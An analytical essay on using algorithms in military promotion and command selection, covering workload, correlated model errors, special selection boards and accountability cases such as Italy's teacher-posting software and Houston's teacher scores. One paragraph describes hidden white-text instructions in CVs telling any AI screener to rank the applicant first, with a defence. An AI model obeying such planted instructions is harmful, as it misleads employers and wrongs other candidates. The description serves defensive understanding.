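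The Navy may already have the data to test whether fatigue affects board members' scores. It gives records to members at random, so strong and weak candidates should be spread fairly evenly through the day. If its software stores the time of each vote, analysts could compare morning scores with late-afternoon scores.

Some remedies for fatigue, such as the extra breaks or shorter days that Corbett recommends, would make boards take longer. Another option is to give members less to read. For its 2021 boards on officers' schooling, the Air Force showed members only the last five years of each record. Members scored the files faster, according to RAND research that Corbett cites, but officers with valuable training from before that period were at a disadvantage.

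### The special operations panel

If each of the special operations panel's 15 members spends five minutes on each of the 332 flying officers' records, the panel needs 415 hours in total, or nearly 28 hours per member. If a program ranks the records first and the members read only the quarter nearest the cut line, reading those 83 records takes about 104 hours. Adding a random tenth of the other records to check the program brings the total to about 135 hours.

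| Arrangement | Members' hours |
| --- | --- |
| All 15 members read every file | 415 |
| All 15 read the quarter nearest the cut line | 104 |
| The same, plus a random tenth of the rest | 135 |
| Five members read each file, with no program | 138 |

The last row shows that the panel could save almost as much time by giving each file fewer readers. The scores would be less reliable, but perhaps not by much. If the members agree with one another as well as individual raters on the officer-training boards did, the average of five members' scores would correlate at about 0.96 with the average of all 15. Staff would have to adjust for harsh and lenient scorers, because different members would read different files.

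The example also assumes that every file takes equally long, although close cases probably take longer. If a file near the cut line takes 11 minutes and any other takes three, the average is still five minutes, but reading only the files near the line takes 228 hours. The saving falls from 311 hours to 187 because the program removes the files that people were already reading quickly.

### The work that moves elsewhere

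Boards already depend on a lot of clerical work. Navy Personnel Command scanned 4,424,817 images into personnel files in fiscal 2013, according to MilitarySpot, and routine documents took about 30 days to appear. A board member can read a scanned page, but a program needs it converted to text. RAND ran into this problem with the Air Force's older reports.

Retraining a model each year requires new human scores as well as new reports. If a board reads only the files that the program passes, nobody scores the ones it rejects, and the next version has to be trained on old scores for weak files. Someone therefore has to keep scoring a sample of all the files. Newton and Masaitis propose that members score 10 to 20 per cent by hand, which would provide these scores and take about 42 to 83 hours in the special operations example.

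Checking for bias takes time too. MeriTalk reports that a team reviews each step of the Army software's recommendations. According to MyBaseGuide's *The Air Force is Testing AI for Promotion Boards*, the Air Force's AI team has grown from 30 people to about 100, though it works on much more than promotion boards. Military Times (2026) reported that the team is also preparing to train others in the basics of AI.

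Explaining decisions could become another new task. Army boards mostly avoid it now because Human Resources Command doesn't tell soldiers how they ranked against their peers. Once a program can give a reason for every score, officers it rejects will probably ask for one. MyBaseGuide expects some of those a board passes over to complain that an algorithm sorted the records before the board read them.

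A rough calculation shows how these tasks could use up the saving. With the random check included, the program saves the special operations panel 280 hours a year. Suppose it takes 1,000 hours to build, and that retraining, bias checks and questions from candidates take another 100 hours a year. The net saving is then 180 hours a year, and it takes about five and a half years to recover the time spent building the program. A serious mistake that led to a rehearing as long as a special selection board would cancel at least a year's saving.

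Checking forms before a board meets can prevent some rehearings. Air Force Reserve staff need to check only a tenth of the promotion recommendation forms for each board, but they check them all, and in one year this helped catch more than 350 errors.

The calculation would favor automation more if a service used one program for many boards, although a model trained for one grade may need refitting for the next. The calculation also treats everyone's hours as equal, but a service may reasonably decide to spend 200 hours of analysts' time to save 200 hours of generals' time.

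No armed force appears to have published an audited figure for the work saved by automation in 2025 or 2026. Task & Purpose and MeriTalk gave no figure for hours saved when they covered the Army's pilot for sergeants' boards in October 2025. In May 2026 the Air Force's senior enlisted leader described its experiments only in general terms. An audit would have to compare the hours worked by board members, support staff and analysts before and after automation, on boards with similar numbers of candidates.

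### What people do with the freed time

The Army meant to use the time AutoCSL saved to assess the officers it invited, but the assessment took far more time than AutoCSL had saved. In 2020 the assessment used 24 panels, each with five voting members, including three generals. If each panel sat for a 40-hour week, the voting members alone spent 4,800 hours, more than eight times the highest estimate for reading the files. Spain reports that 72 generals took part and that travel, supplies and other expenses came to $2.5 million. By 2023 the assessment also covered colonels and sergeants major and had a staff of 482 soldiers.

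The extra time changed the results. Of the 436 battalion commanders selected in 2020, 150 would not have been chosen on their files alone. The old system would also have selected 25 officers whom the panels found unready, many because of strong evidence of toxic behaviour. Spain, who advised the programme and moderated one of its panels, thinks the new commanders were better, but wrote this before they had taken command.

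In 2025 the Army cancelled the assessment and went back to boards that read files, according to Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders*. A former officer who had worked on three of the assessments said the key comments in an evaluation averaged 18 words, so five evaluations came to "the equivalent of two tweets". It isn't clear whether AutoCSL still screens the files, but the Army can no longer justify it as a way to free time for the assessment.

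The special operations panel wants to use the saved time more modestly, for the discussion of squadrons that it now has to cut short. In the example with the random check, each member saves nearly 19 hours.

Senior officers may also learn from reading files, and they would lose that if they stopped. Researchers don't seem to have measured this. The nearest evidence is from the 2020 assessment, when some generals told the organisers afterwards that they were grateful to be reminded of the problems facing younger leaders. But those generals had spent days hearing officers answer questions, and senior officers probably learn much less from reading a file for 90 seconds.

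Reading hundreds of ordinary files at least shows a board member what is typical. A member who sees only the close cases loses this standard of comparison and may start to treat small differences as large ones. Members could keep that standard by reading a random sample of all the files before the close cases, and their scores for the sample could also be used to retrain the program.

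## What selection mistakes cost and how they are put right

The time a board spends is small compared with the harm done by putting the wrong officer in command or ending the wrong career. Board members suffer little of that harm. It falls mostly on candidates who are wrongly rejected and on people who serve under poor leaders who were wrongly selected.

### Who pays

Under section 627 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, an officer below colonel has "failed of selection" if a promotion board considers them at or after the normal point and doesn't select them. A second failure can end a career. Missing command does less formal damage, but the damage lasts. Close to 90 per cent of Army generals once commanded a battalion, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, so an officer who is never invited to compete for command has probably lost the chance of becoming a general.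 The service also loses, without ever finding out, if the officer it rejected would have done better than the one it picked.

A bad battalion commander affects several hundred soldiers for the whole tour. Some of them complain or leave, which may expose the mistake. It can also stay hidden for years, because only an officer's superiors write his evaluation reports. In its 2020 assessment, the Army judged 25 officers unready even though the old boards would have accepted their files.

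A service sees the bad commanders it selected but not the good ones it turned away, so it tends to learn only to be stricter. Each inquiry into a failed commander suggests a reason to tighten selection, but no one investigates when a rejected major leaves and does well elsewhere.

### When a later stage can catch the mistake

Suppose a false rejection costs *A*, a false selection costs *B*, and a candidate has a probability *p* of being suitable. Rejecting the candidate has an expected cost of *p* × *A*, and selecting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Selecting is therefore better when

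*p* > *B* / (*A* + *B*)

If selecting a bad commander does three times as much harm as passing over a good one, the service should select only candidates it is at least 75 per cent sure will be good.

An early screen can afford to be more generous. Say that a later stage catches 80 per cent of the weak candidates who get through, and that assessing each candidate costs a twentieth of *A*. The screen should then pass anyone with a probability above about 41 per cent. If the later stage catches only 30 per cent of weak candidates, the figure rises to 69 per cent. (A final board with a fixed number of places has less freedom, because each wrong choice also turns away somebody better.)

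Tom Malejko, who built the Army's command algorithm, described the process to DefenseScoop as "a multiple hurdle selection strategy". In 2023, the next hurdle after the algorithm was an assessment that used information the algorithm didn't have. Its panel saw a report on each candidate built from confidential comments, which is a good way to catch someone who impresses superiors and bullies everyone else. The U.S. Army promised the commenters that nobody would trace their comments back to them.

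The Army has since cancelled the assessment and gone back to boards that read files. If an algorithm still screened candidates for such a board, both would use the same reports, so the board would probably catch fewer of the algorithm's false selections. The algorithm would then need a stricter cut line than in 2023 and would turn away more good officers.

### Why a model's mistakes come in groups

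When several people score a file, some are too harsh and others too generous, and part of the error cancels. If each of *n* members is typically off by *s*, and any two members' errors correlate at *r*, their average is typically off by

*s* × √[(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*]

If a board has five members whose errors are independent, their average rating is typically off by 0.45*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of one member's error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically off by 0.66*s*. If the members all make the same errors, the average is no more accurate than one member's rating.

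When a single model scores every file, no other scorer offsets its errors. On a five-member board, a colonel who doesn't understand intelligence officers' reports distorts a fifth of each score, and another member may understand them well. When a model scores those reports wrongly, the whole score is wrong for every officer whose file contains them.

Board members share errors too, and some procedures make this worse. In the Navy, members hear one colleague's briefing and see that colleague's grade before they vote. In *Assessing the Impact of Removing Demographic Indicators from Military Selection Boards*, Eliezer, Roberts and colleagues (2024) suggest that the Navy and Marine Corps consider hiding members' grades from one another. Their team at the Institute for Defense Analyses interviewed 131 people who had sat on boards or helped to run them. Many thought that racial and gender disparities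 arose before the board met, for example through unfair evaluations. Every member sees the same evaluations, so adding members doesn't reduce the effect of an unfair one.

The team's statistics give some support to the interviewees, who had an obvious interest in defending boards. Minority officers' promotion rates did not change significantly when the Army and Navy removed photographs from files and the Air Force removed a marker of minority status. This is evidence about one kind of error that board members might share, but they could still share others.

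Suppose a process wrongly rejects 5 per cent of candidates. If the mistakes are spread evenly across branches, a branch with 80 candidates loses about four and hardly notices. If they are concentrated in that branch, it might lose 30 and have too few commanders for years. But somebody is much more likely to notice 30 missing officers than four, and one correction may bring them all back.

### The missing intelligence officers

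The Army's command algorithm made a mistake of this kind, concentrated in one group, when it left out military intelligence officers. Task & Purpose reported that Maj. Gen. Hope Rampy blamed "the wording that was in those evaluation reports for certain branches of officers". Staff had to add 30 or more officers, or about 4 per cent of that year's list if it was about as long as the 2020 one.

A model can undervalue an officer because of how his report is worded. Suppose infantry commanders often call a captain "the best company commander in my battalion", and the model learns to associate that phrase with high scores. An intelligence captain who spends the same years running a team of analysts is described in his report as "the finest analyst in the division". Few past reports contain that phrase, so it doesn't raise his score, although even a board member who had never worked in intelligence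 would understand what it meant.

The captain would lose a little on every such report, and so would everyone else in his branch. Malejko's team had kept the officer's branch out of the training data, so the model had no direct way to learn that intelligence officers' raters praise people in different words. Leaving out the branch stops a model from marking a branch down directly, but also from adjusting for the way each branch's raters write.

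The mistake was fairly easy to correct because it happened at an early screen. An invitation gave an officer a place in the next round, so inviting 30 more people took no command away from anyone.

Neither Task & Purpose nor MeriTalk reports how staff noticed that the officers were missing. The Army had at least three chances to notice. In 2023 the branches reviewed the ranked list before its release, and Malejko's team could check the results by branch. The candidates had also opted in to the competition, as DVIDS reported, so an officer could see that his name was missing when the Army published its list that July.

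These checks suit a group like military intelligence, which has its own career managers and its own code in the personnel database. They are much less likely to find officers whose only common trait is the wording of their reports. Officers who spent several years working for civilians or a foreign army might have oddly worded reports too, but no career manager looks after them as a group, and each would probably assume he had simply ranked too low.

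Statistics don't help much with small groups either. The 2020 assessment took about 39 per cent of the eligible officers. At that rate, the chance that five officers of ordinary quality would all miss out is about 8 per cent. For ten officers it is less than 1 per cent, but staff who checked 200 such groups should expect to find one or two in which everyone missed out, even if the model had no faults.

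It would be better to look for unusual files instead of unusual groups. Software can measure how much a report's wording differs from that of the reports in the training data. Staff could then read the rejected files with the most unusual wording, whoever wrote them, without having to guess beforehand which officers' files the model handles badly.

### The wrong answer key

In 2026 the Air Force used an outdated answer key for its security forces airmen. The mistake didn't involve AI, but it closely resembles the Army's. When an organisation applies one rule to every case, an error in that rule affects many cases at once, whether the rule is a random forest or an answer key.

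The resulting list looked normal. It had the correct number of names, 586, and 451 of them were right, compared with about 150 if staff had drawn the names by lot. Someone who checked the number of promotions or looked quickly for surprising names might well have found nothing wrong.

Staff found the error only after releasing the results, but they could have caught it earlier by checking the answers to each question. If nearly all of the strongest candidates get the same question "wrong", the answer key is probably incorrect. Officials called the error "highly unprecedented", according to Jowers. ABC News' *Air Force revokes more than 100 promotions after testing snafu* (2026) reports that officials were considering further safeguards.

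The Air Force corrected the mistake quickly but kept to its quota, so it had to tell 135 airmen who had done nothing wrong that they would not be promoted after all. It planned to tell the 135 who should have been selected about a week later. The senior enlisted leader, David Wolfe, said that the correction would be "hard for everyone impacted". The Air Force could have promoted both groups, but that would have exceeded the quota by 23 per cent.

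### Writing for the machine

Some errors are deliberate. The Army limits how many officers can get the top box on a report, but it doesn't limit written praise. If only some raters learned which phrases the model rewards, their officers would take places from officers whose raters hadn't, even if no candidate cheated.

Raters can also tailor reports to a board, though to a lesser extent than to a scoring program. A National Guard board for sergeants "relies heavily on accurate and well-written" reports, according to a DefenseScoop photo caption, and experienced raters know what such boards like to read. But they can't send a board 20 drafts to see which one scores best, as they could in an afternoon with access to the scoring program. A service that wants to give raters automated feedback should therefore not show them the real score.

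Chatbots make good phrasing available to everybody, which could help officers whose raters write badly. But if most narratives come from the same few chatbots, they will sound alike, and selection decisions will depend more on the box checks. A language model that scores reports might also favour prose in its own style. Staff could test for this by having a chatbot rewrite some old reports without changing the facts, then checking whether the scores rise.

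Civilian applicants can manipulate automated screening more easily because they write their own CVs. An applicant can add an instruction in tiny white text telling any AI that reads the page to rank this candidate first. A recruiter won't see the instruction, but software that extracts the text will pass it to the language model, which may follow it. A random forest can't follow instructions, though hidden keywords could still raise the score it gives the applicant. An employer can defend against hidden text by scoring only the text visible in an image of the page.

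Military files are safer because supervisors write the reports and staff assemble the record. The weak point is the letter an officer may send to the board. Any service that gives those letters to a language model should check them the same way.

### How a special selection board works

US officers can ask for a second hearing if something went wrong with the first. Section 628 of the U.S. Code provides for a special selection board in two situations.

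| What went wrong | Must the service hold a special board? | What happens if it doesn't select the officer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An administrative error kept the officer's record from the board | Yes | It counts as a failure of selection for ranks below general |
| The board acted unlawfully, made a material error or lacked material information | No, but it may | It adds no further failure |

In both cases the special board considers the record as the original board should have seen it. It compares that record with samples of records from officers the original board selected and officers it didn't. If the special board selects the officer, and the promotion goes through, he gets the rank, pay and seniority he would have had if the original board had selected him. The law also applies to an officer who dies while the case is going on.

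*DAFI36-2501* (2024) sets out the Department of the Air Force's procedure and also governs its ordinary boards. Members of the reviewing board read the instructions that the original board received. They score the officer's record along with sample records, called benchmarks, without knowing which is which. If documents are missing from some files, staff remove them from all the files so that members can't use the gaps to tell the records apart. To succeed, the officer must outscore every benchmark that the original board rejected and at least tie with one that it selected.

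A special board has no quota, so it can promote the officer without taking a place from anyone else, unlike the Air Force's correction of the sergeants' test. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Special Selection Boards (SSBs)*, the service also uses benchmarks in its supplemental boards for enlisted people.

An officer who wants a special board should normally apply within three years of discovering the error, and the Air Force usually refuses if he could have found and fixed it beforehand with reasonable care. This second rule is sensible for a missing medal, but it would make little sense if a program had misread his reports, because checking his file would not reveal the mistake.

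If the record itself is wrong or unjust, the officer can go to a correction board, which can change it and order a special board to consider the corrected record. Courts generally can't consider a complaint about non-selection until a special board has dealt with the case, though they can review a refusal to hold one.

The remedies for false selections are narrower. Before a board's list is approved, the Air Force Secretary can recommend removing an officer because of new derogatory information, which the officer normally gets to see and answer. *Title 10, §628a* of the U.S. Code requires a service to hold a special review board if credible adverse information about a selected officer never reached the promotion board. Both remedies are meant for cases like misconduct, so an officer doesn't lose a promotion because another major would have been slightly better.

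### Ten benchmarks and one major

Regular boards passed over Major Alger Haselrig of the Air Force for promotion to lieutenant colonel three times in 1991 and 1992, according to the United States Court of Federal Claims in *Haselrig v. United States*. He asked the correction board to change his record in February 1993. It refused, and the Air Force retired him that October. In 1995 the correction board reopened the case on its own initiative and raised his ratings in reports from the 1970s. By then witnesses were hard to find, and one colonel who had written in support of the change thought he was the only evaluator left.

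A special board then decided that Haselrig should have become a major in 1985, a year earlier than he did. An error early in a career can change the date of every later competition, and in this case Haselrig should also have competed for lieutenant colonel in 1990, so he was due another hearing for that year. In all, special boards turned him down for lieutenant colonel five times, the last in November 1996.

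Haselrig argued that the special boards were stricter than the original ones. He produced figures showing that the regular board in 1990 had promoted 99.8 per cent of officers at the normal point who had a "Definitely Promote" recommendation, while special boards had promoted only 21 per cent of those who, like him, got the recommendation through a later correction. The two groups aren't really alike, though, because most officers who get the recommendation at the time probably have excellent files in other respects, while someone who gets it years later may have had a middling file all along.

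An officer whose record is reconsidered faces a hard test. At the time, the Air Force used ten benchmarks, the five best officers whom the original board had rejected and the five weakest it had selected. These officers are on either side of the cut line, where scores depend most on chance. If the reconsidered record and all ten benchmarks were equally good, only chance would separate their scores. The officer has to beat all five rejected benchmarks, and the probability of doing so would be one in six, or about 17 per cent. An ordinary board would select an officer right on the line about half the time.

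A somewhat stronger officer is at a disadvantage too. If scoring errors follow a bell curve, an officer who is better than all ten benchmarks by one standard deviation of those errors would pass a special board about 45 per cent of the time, while an ordinary board would select the same officer about 84 per cent of the time. The Air Force accepts in its instruction that "some inversion is expected", meaning that a special board will score some rejected benchmarks above selected ones. Yet under its rule, a single lucky score for a rejected benchmark can defeat the officer.

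Haselrig couldn't check how close he had come to promotion, because the service destroys its boards' scores once officials approve the results. The court held that judges could review whether a special board's procedure was lawful, though they can't decide who deserves promotion.

### If no board had sat

A special selection board tries to recreate an earlier competition. If a program had run that competition, the service could recreate it much more exactly by correcting the officer's file, running the same version of the program and comparing the new score with the old cut line. Suppose the line was 4.50 and the correction raises the officer's score from 4.41 to 4.58. The service would know that he should have been selected, without having to guess how five colonels would have judged his file. If the program always gives the same file the same score, an officer who belongs just above the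 line passes every time, instead of one time in six. The rerun would also take far fewer hours than the 200 to 280 that the Air Force Reserve spends on a special board.

To be able to rerun a selection, the service has to keep the program, its settings, the files it read and the cut line for as long as officers can appeal. It could not rerun the selection if it deleted these records, as the Air Force deletes its boards' scores.

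Rerunning the program only helps when the error was in the file. The intelligence officers' files were correct but the model scored them wrongly, so running it again would have produced the same list. A retrained model would have been fairer to them, but it would also have changed other officers' scores. In a final selection with a fixed number of places, adding 30 officers to the list would remove 30 others, some of whom might already be in their new jobs. The service would have to choose between taking promotions back, as it did with the sergeants, and adding places, as it does after a special selection board.

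It could instead ask people to read the disputed files, but they would have no earlier human judgement to recreate, because the program would have chosen the benchmarks on both sides of the line. Colonels would probably disagree with the program's ranking more often than with another board's, so they would give more of the rejected benchmarks high scores. It would then be even harder for the officer to beat them all, and he would have to meet a standard that nobody had applied to the other candidates.

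Section 628 was written for decisions made by boards. It covers promotion boards that a service Secretary convenes under two named provisions, so it probably wouldn't have helped the intelligence officers, who had missed an invitation to compete for command. It also requires an error of law, fact or administration, or missing information. A board member's poor judgement isn't enough. Congress had no reason in 1980 to consider whether a program's misreading of a phrase counts as an error or as poor judgement. If it lets the services use such programs to promote officers, it could settle the matter by giving an officer the right to have people reread his reports whenever staff find that the program misread similar ones.

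## Who answers for an automated selection

A special selection board can give an officer the promotion he should have had, but it doesn't tell him who made the original mistake or why. People who want somebody to be "accountable" for a selection may be asking for any of these:

- someone to blame if the decision was careless or unfair
- someone who must give the candidate reasons
- someone able to change the result

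A selection process can provide someone who explains a decision, someone who made it, or someone who can reverse it, without providing the other two. For example, a personnel clerk may be able to explain a rejection without having made it or being able to reverse it.

### How boards, formulas and models compare

| Method | Someone to blame | Someone who must give reasons | Someone able to change the result |
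| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret-ballot board | The members as a group | Usually nobody | A special selection board, or the officials who approve the list |
| Points formula | Whoever set the weights | Staff can show the candidate every mark | Staff can correct a wrong mark, but different weights need a new rule |
| Trained model | Its developers, the people whose scores trained it and the official who adopted it all have a share | Depends on the type of model | Staff can correct a file and rerun the program, and officials can add names |

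Boards explain their decisions poorly. Their discussions are confidential, the Air Force destroys the members' scores once officials approve the results, and the Army doesn't tell soldiers how they ranked. Suppose five members give a major a total of 40.5 and the cut line is 41. One member may have misread a report, but the major can't find out who, or what the others thought of him. All five took an oath and the service knows their names, yet nobody can show that a particular member kept him from being promoted.

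With a points formula, an airman gets much better reasons for his result, but to learn why the specialty test is worth 100 points, he has to ask whoever set the weights.

An accurate explanation of a trained model's score may still be of little use. Staff might tell a captain that he scored low because his reports lacked phrases like "best in the battalion". That explains the score but is no reason to think he would command badly. If the model is a neural network, staff may not even be able to explain the score.

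Gelder and colleagues point out that because a model links inputs to outputs explicitly, it can force an organisation to rank values it would rather leave unranked. Suppose a service can narrow the gap in promotion rates between two groups only by accepting a less accurate model. A board can avoid that choice or make it differently from file to file, but with a model, someone has to make it before the program runs, and candidates can then ask that person to defend it.

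### Whether anyone is left to blame

The argument that automation leaves nobody responsible starts from the plausible idea that people can fairly be blamed only for what they could control and foresee. Suppose a trained model wrongly rejects a good officer. The colonels whose old scores trained it were judging other people. The data scientist chose the type of model but never saw this officer's file. The general who signed the list approved hundreds of names at once. Each of them contributed a little to the rejection, but none of them decided on it, and it makes no sense to punish a program.

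In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) lists it among four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum found in computing. The others are bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies owning software without being liable for it.

Boards also divide responsibility among many people, though, and a secret ballot conceals how each member voted. With an automated system, someone still decided to adopt the program, and an official who adopts one without testing it is negligent in a familiar way. But automation does remove the step in which one person reads an officer's file, decides, and knows if he only skimmed it.

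Organisations can also use a program to avoid blame they deserve. In *The Machinery of Government*, a study of automation in Italian public administration, Huyskes found a tendency to "blame the algorithm" when something went wrong. A lawyer told Huyskes that what might look like human error is "hidden behind the system". Of the 35 people Huyskes wanted to interview, only 14 agreed. One government agency answered a request for information about an algorithm by saying it didn't use algorithms, only computer systems.

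### When the reviewer takes the blame

Elish, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, worries about nearly the opposite problem, that the person nearest the machine will be blamed for a failure he or she had little power to prevent. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame and protects the machine's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

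One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to two junior pilots who had mostly flown highly automated aircraft. One pushed the nose down while the other pulled it up, and neither could tell from the controls what the other was doing. At one point the stall warning stopped because the aircraft's angle was too extreme for the computer to accept, so the warning sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

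An officer who reviews a program's list could similarly have to answer for the program's choices. In 2023 the Army's branches had one Friday morning to suggest changes to the list its command algorithm had produced. If a commander on that list had later turned out to be a bully, an inquiry could have asked why the branch didn't object, even though the reviewers had not built the program and had only hours to check the list.

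Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised failures. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, but its operators largely escaped blame. The accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

A scandal over selection would usually involve a bad commander, since wrong rejections seldom come to light. Reviewers who expect to be blamed for such a scandal have a reason to reject any candidate they doubt.

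Elish's evidence is a handful of accidents and the press coverage of them, so it can't show how often reviewers take unfair blame. But *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also warns against "scapegoating" reviewers, because failures in human-in-the-loop systems are often outside their control. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the people who review an AI system's results to the people whose choices shaped the product. In a selection, those people would include whoever picked the training data, set the cut line and decided how many hours the reviewers got.

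### What job the reviewer has

The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what the person is for. A reviewer might be there to correct errors, give reasons, respect the dignity of the people affected, slow the process down or be liable if it fails.

A reviewer needs different things for each of these jobs. To correct errors, a reviewer of promotions needs time, the rejected files and the power to restore a name. To give reasons, the reviewer has to understand how the program reached its score and be free to tell the candidate. To take the blame, the reviewer only has to sign. An organisation that asks for a signature without providing the rest has created Elish's crumple zone, whatever it calls the role.

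Crootof and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in an algorithm and add a person because people are good at what the algorithm does badly. But combining people and algorithms creates problems of its own, so the law should regulate the whole system, not just require that it include a human.

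### The Italian teachers

Italy's 2015 school reform, known as the Buona Scuola ("good school"), included a one-off plan to hire about 100,000 teachers on permanent contracts. Software decided where they would work. By law, it should have considered each teacher's preferred provinces and types of post in order.

A group of upper secondary teachers from Puglia, in southern Italy, were posted to lower secondary schools in distant provinces to teach subjects that were new to them. A few weeks later, in the next round of hiring, colleagues who ranked below them got posts in their own subjects near home. The teachers complained that they were given no reasons for the decisions and that no official had looked at their cases.

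The ministry used software again in 2016, this time to process 210,000 transfer requests from teachers. The software sent about 10,000 teachers to the wrong places, according to newspaper figures repeated in *Automating Society Report 2020* (Chiusi, 2020). Two teachers with autistic children had to move from Calabria to Tuscany.

A teachers' union, Gilda, asked to see the algorithm. The ministry provided a written description but refused to release the source code, which a contractor, HPE Services, had written. The ministry said the code was intellectual property and not an administrative document. In March 2017 the regional administrative court in Rome ruled for the union (TAR Lazio, 2017). The court reasoned that the software was in effect the procedure because it alone determined where each teacher went, so the teachers had a right to see it.

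Seeing the code didn't settle who was at fault. The union's four engineers reported that one part of the program was in COBOL, a language from the 1950s, and the rest was in C. They also reported that lines of code and the description of the database were missing. According to Molise Tabloid, they couldn't tell whether the ministry or the contractor had run the teachers' data through the program. The engineers were working for one side in the dispute, but the missing code and database description are a serious problem either way.

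Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on the 2015 postings in April 2019 (Consiglio di Stato, 2019). It thought that public bodies should generally be encouraged to automate large, repetitive tasks with objective criteria, partly because a program prevents interference by negligent or malicious officials. But it held that the rule the software applies is an administrative act like any other. People must be able to find out who wrote it, how they developed it, what it gives priority to and which data it uses. The authority must also explain the rule in language that citizens and judges can follow, and a court must be able to review it fully.

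Nobody could explain to the judges why lower-ranked teachers had done better, and the judges held that the lack of an explanation alone made the procedure unlawful. They also found the results irrational. The court had already ordered the ministry in August 2017 to reconsider these teachers without relying on the software. Officials could have changed the results before then, but did so only after the order, and a year later they had found the teachers suitable local posts.

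The second ruling, that December, concerned the 2016 transfers. The ministry argued that the algorithm was simply its own rules in mathematical form. In the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), the judges replied that the ministry had to prove this and had only asserted it. They also dismissed the contractor's interest in secrecy, reasoning that a company that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the need for transparency.

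In this ruling, the court addressed the fear that nobody would be responsible. It quoted a 2017 European Parliament resolution warning that if robots take autonomous decisions, the traditional rules may not identify who must pay for the damage. The court held that the decision always belongs to the public body with the legal power to make it. That body must be able to check the result, and a person must be able to confirm or reject it. The court also required reasons and a power of correction, and it made the institution answerable without the need to find a programmer at fault.

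The two rulings differ on the use of software in discretionary decisions, which matters for promotion boards. In April the court said that an authority can't leave discretion to software and must exercise it when designing the program. In December it saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions. The lower court in Rome was stricter in 2019, allowing software only an auxiliary role and calling full automation a "deleterious Orwellian perspective", as Chiusi reports. The higher court thought comparisons with Orwell should be made with caution.

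The errors have continued despite the rulings. Since 2020 the ministry has used another program to assign supply teachers. AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithm that blew up Italy's school system* explains that when the program passes over a candidate for one vacancy, it treats them as having dropped out. If Anna ranks tenth and the only post she wants goes to the teacher ranked ninth, a second post at the same school can then go to the teacher ranked eleventh. Gilda asked for the files and again received only part of them, although the ministry did release an algorithm's full code to a campaign group after a request in 2022, according to Huyskes. In May 2023 a court in Bari repeated that handing a procedure to an AI system doesn't make it lawful, in a judgment published by La Nuova Procedura Civile (2023).

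### Secret scores in Houston

The Italian ministry had its code but wouldn't share it, whereas the Houston school district in Texas never had the code used to score its teachers. From 2011 the district rated teachers partly by "value added", an estimate of how much each one had improved pupils' test results. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores, which made up half of a teacher's overall rating from 2012 to 2014.

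According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), SAS compared the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain it was. A teacher who scored below −2 was "well below" expectations, and one between −2 and −1 was "below". If a teacher's pupils fell 3 points short, a standard error of 1.4 would give a score of −2.1, while a standard error of 1.6 would give −1.9. A small change in the standard error could therefore move a teacher into the group the district wanted to remove.

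In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of its ineffective teachers, and it judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal. Over the next few years, between 20 and 25 per cent of those teachers left each year. The district said it never dismissed anyone on scores alone, but the judge found evidence that it had.

Under Texas law, a Houston teacher facing dismissal could bring a representative, question witnesses and argue the case before a hearing examiner and then the school board. The examiner and the board could change the result, but no one at the hearings could tell whether the teacher's score was right. SAS treated its scoring algorithm as a trade secret and wouldn't show it to the teachers or the district. The district didn't audit the scores, and it admitted that mistakes could happen and that teachers couldn't reproduce their own scores.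 The teachers' expert had much greater access to the code and still couldn't reproduce them.

The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. In May 2017 the judge held that the Constitution entitles a teacher to know the reason for dismissal in enough detail to show any error in it, and that the evidence "amply" supported the claim that Houston's teachers were not given that detail. The judge ruled for the district on part of the case but let this claim go forward. The two sides settled that October, before a trial. According to the union's press release, reposted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. AFT, the national union, reported that the district also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and set up a panel that included teachers to discuss the rating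 system.

The teachers could bring this claim because they had a legal right to keep jobs they already held. A major who wants to be a lieutenant colonel doesn't have the higher rank yet, so the ruling is a weaker precedent for promotion. The test in the settlement would still be a good one for a promotion program. A service could meet it by letting an independent expert recalculate an officer's score, without publishing anything secret.

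### Who controls the list

The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) notes that US law forbids officials to coerce a promotion board's members or censure them for their recommendations. The rule doesn't mention people who build a scoring program. Yet the small team behind the Army's command algorithm had more influence than any one board member has, because it decided which three parts of an evaluation would count for every candidate.

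A service could give that team similar protection and record who changed each weight and why. It should also fix the weights before it knows who the candidates are.

None of this protects a finished list. A US board's list goes to the service Secretary, then to the Secretary of Defense and the President, who can reject names. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has delayed or blocked promotions of generals and admirals during the Congress that began in 2025. Members of Congress reportedly complained that he gave too little justification, and some observers feared that he was politicising the forces.

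Congress responded in its defence law for fiscal 2026, which requires notice to Congress whenever the President or the Defense Secretary removes an officer's name from a board's report for any reason other than misconduct. By July 2026 a Senate committee had proposed a bill that would also require a detailed explanation if the Defense Secretary held up a nomination for more than 30 days, and would guarantee written notice to every officer whose promotion he delayed. Existing law excuses him from giving that notice in advance when it is "impracticable".

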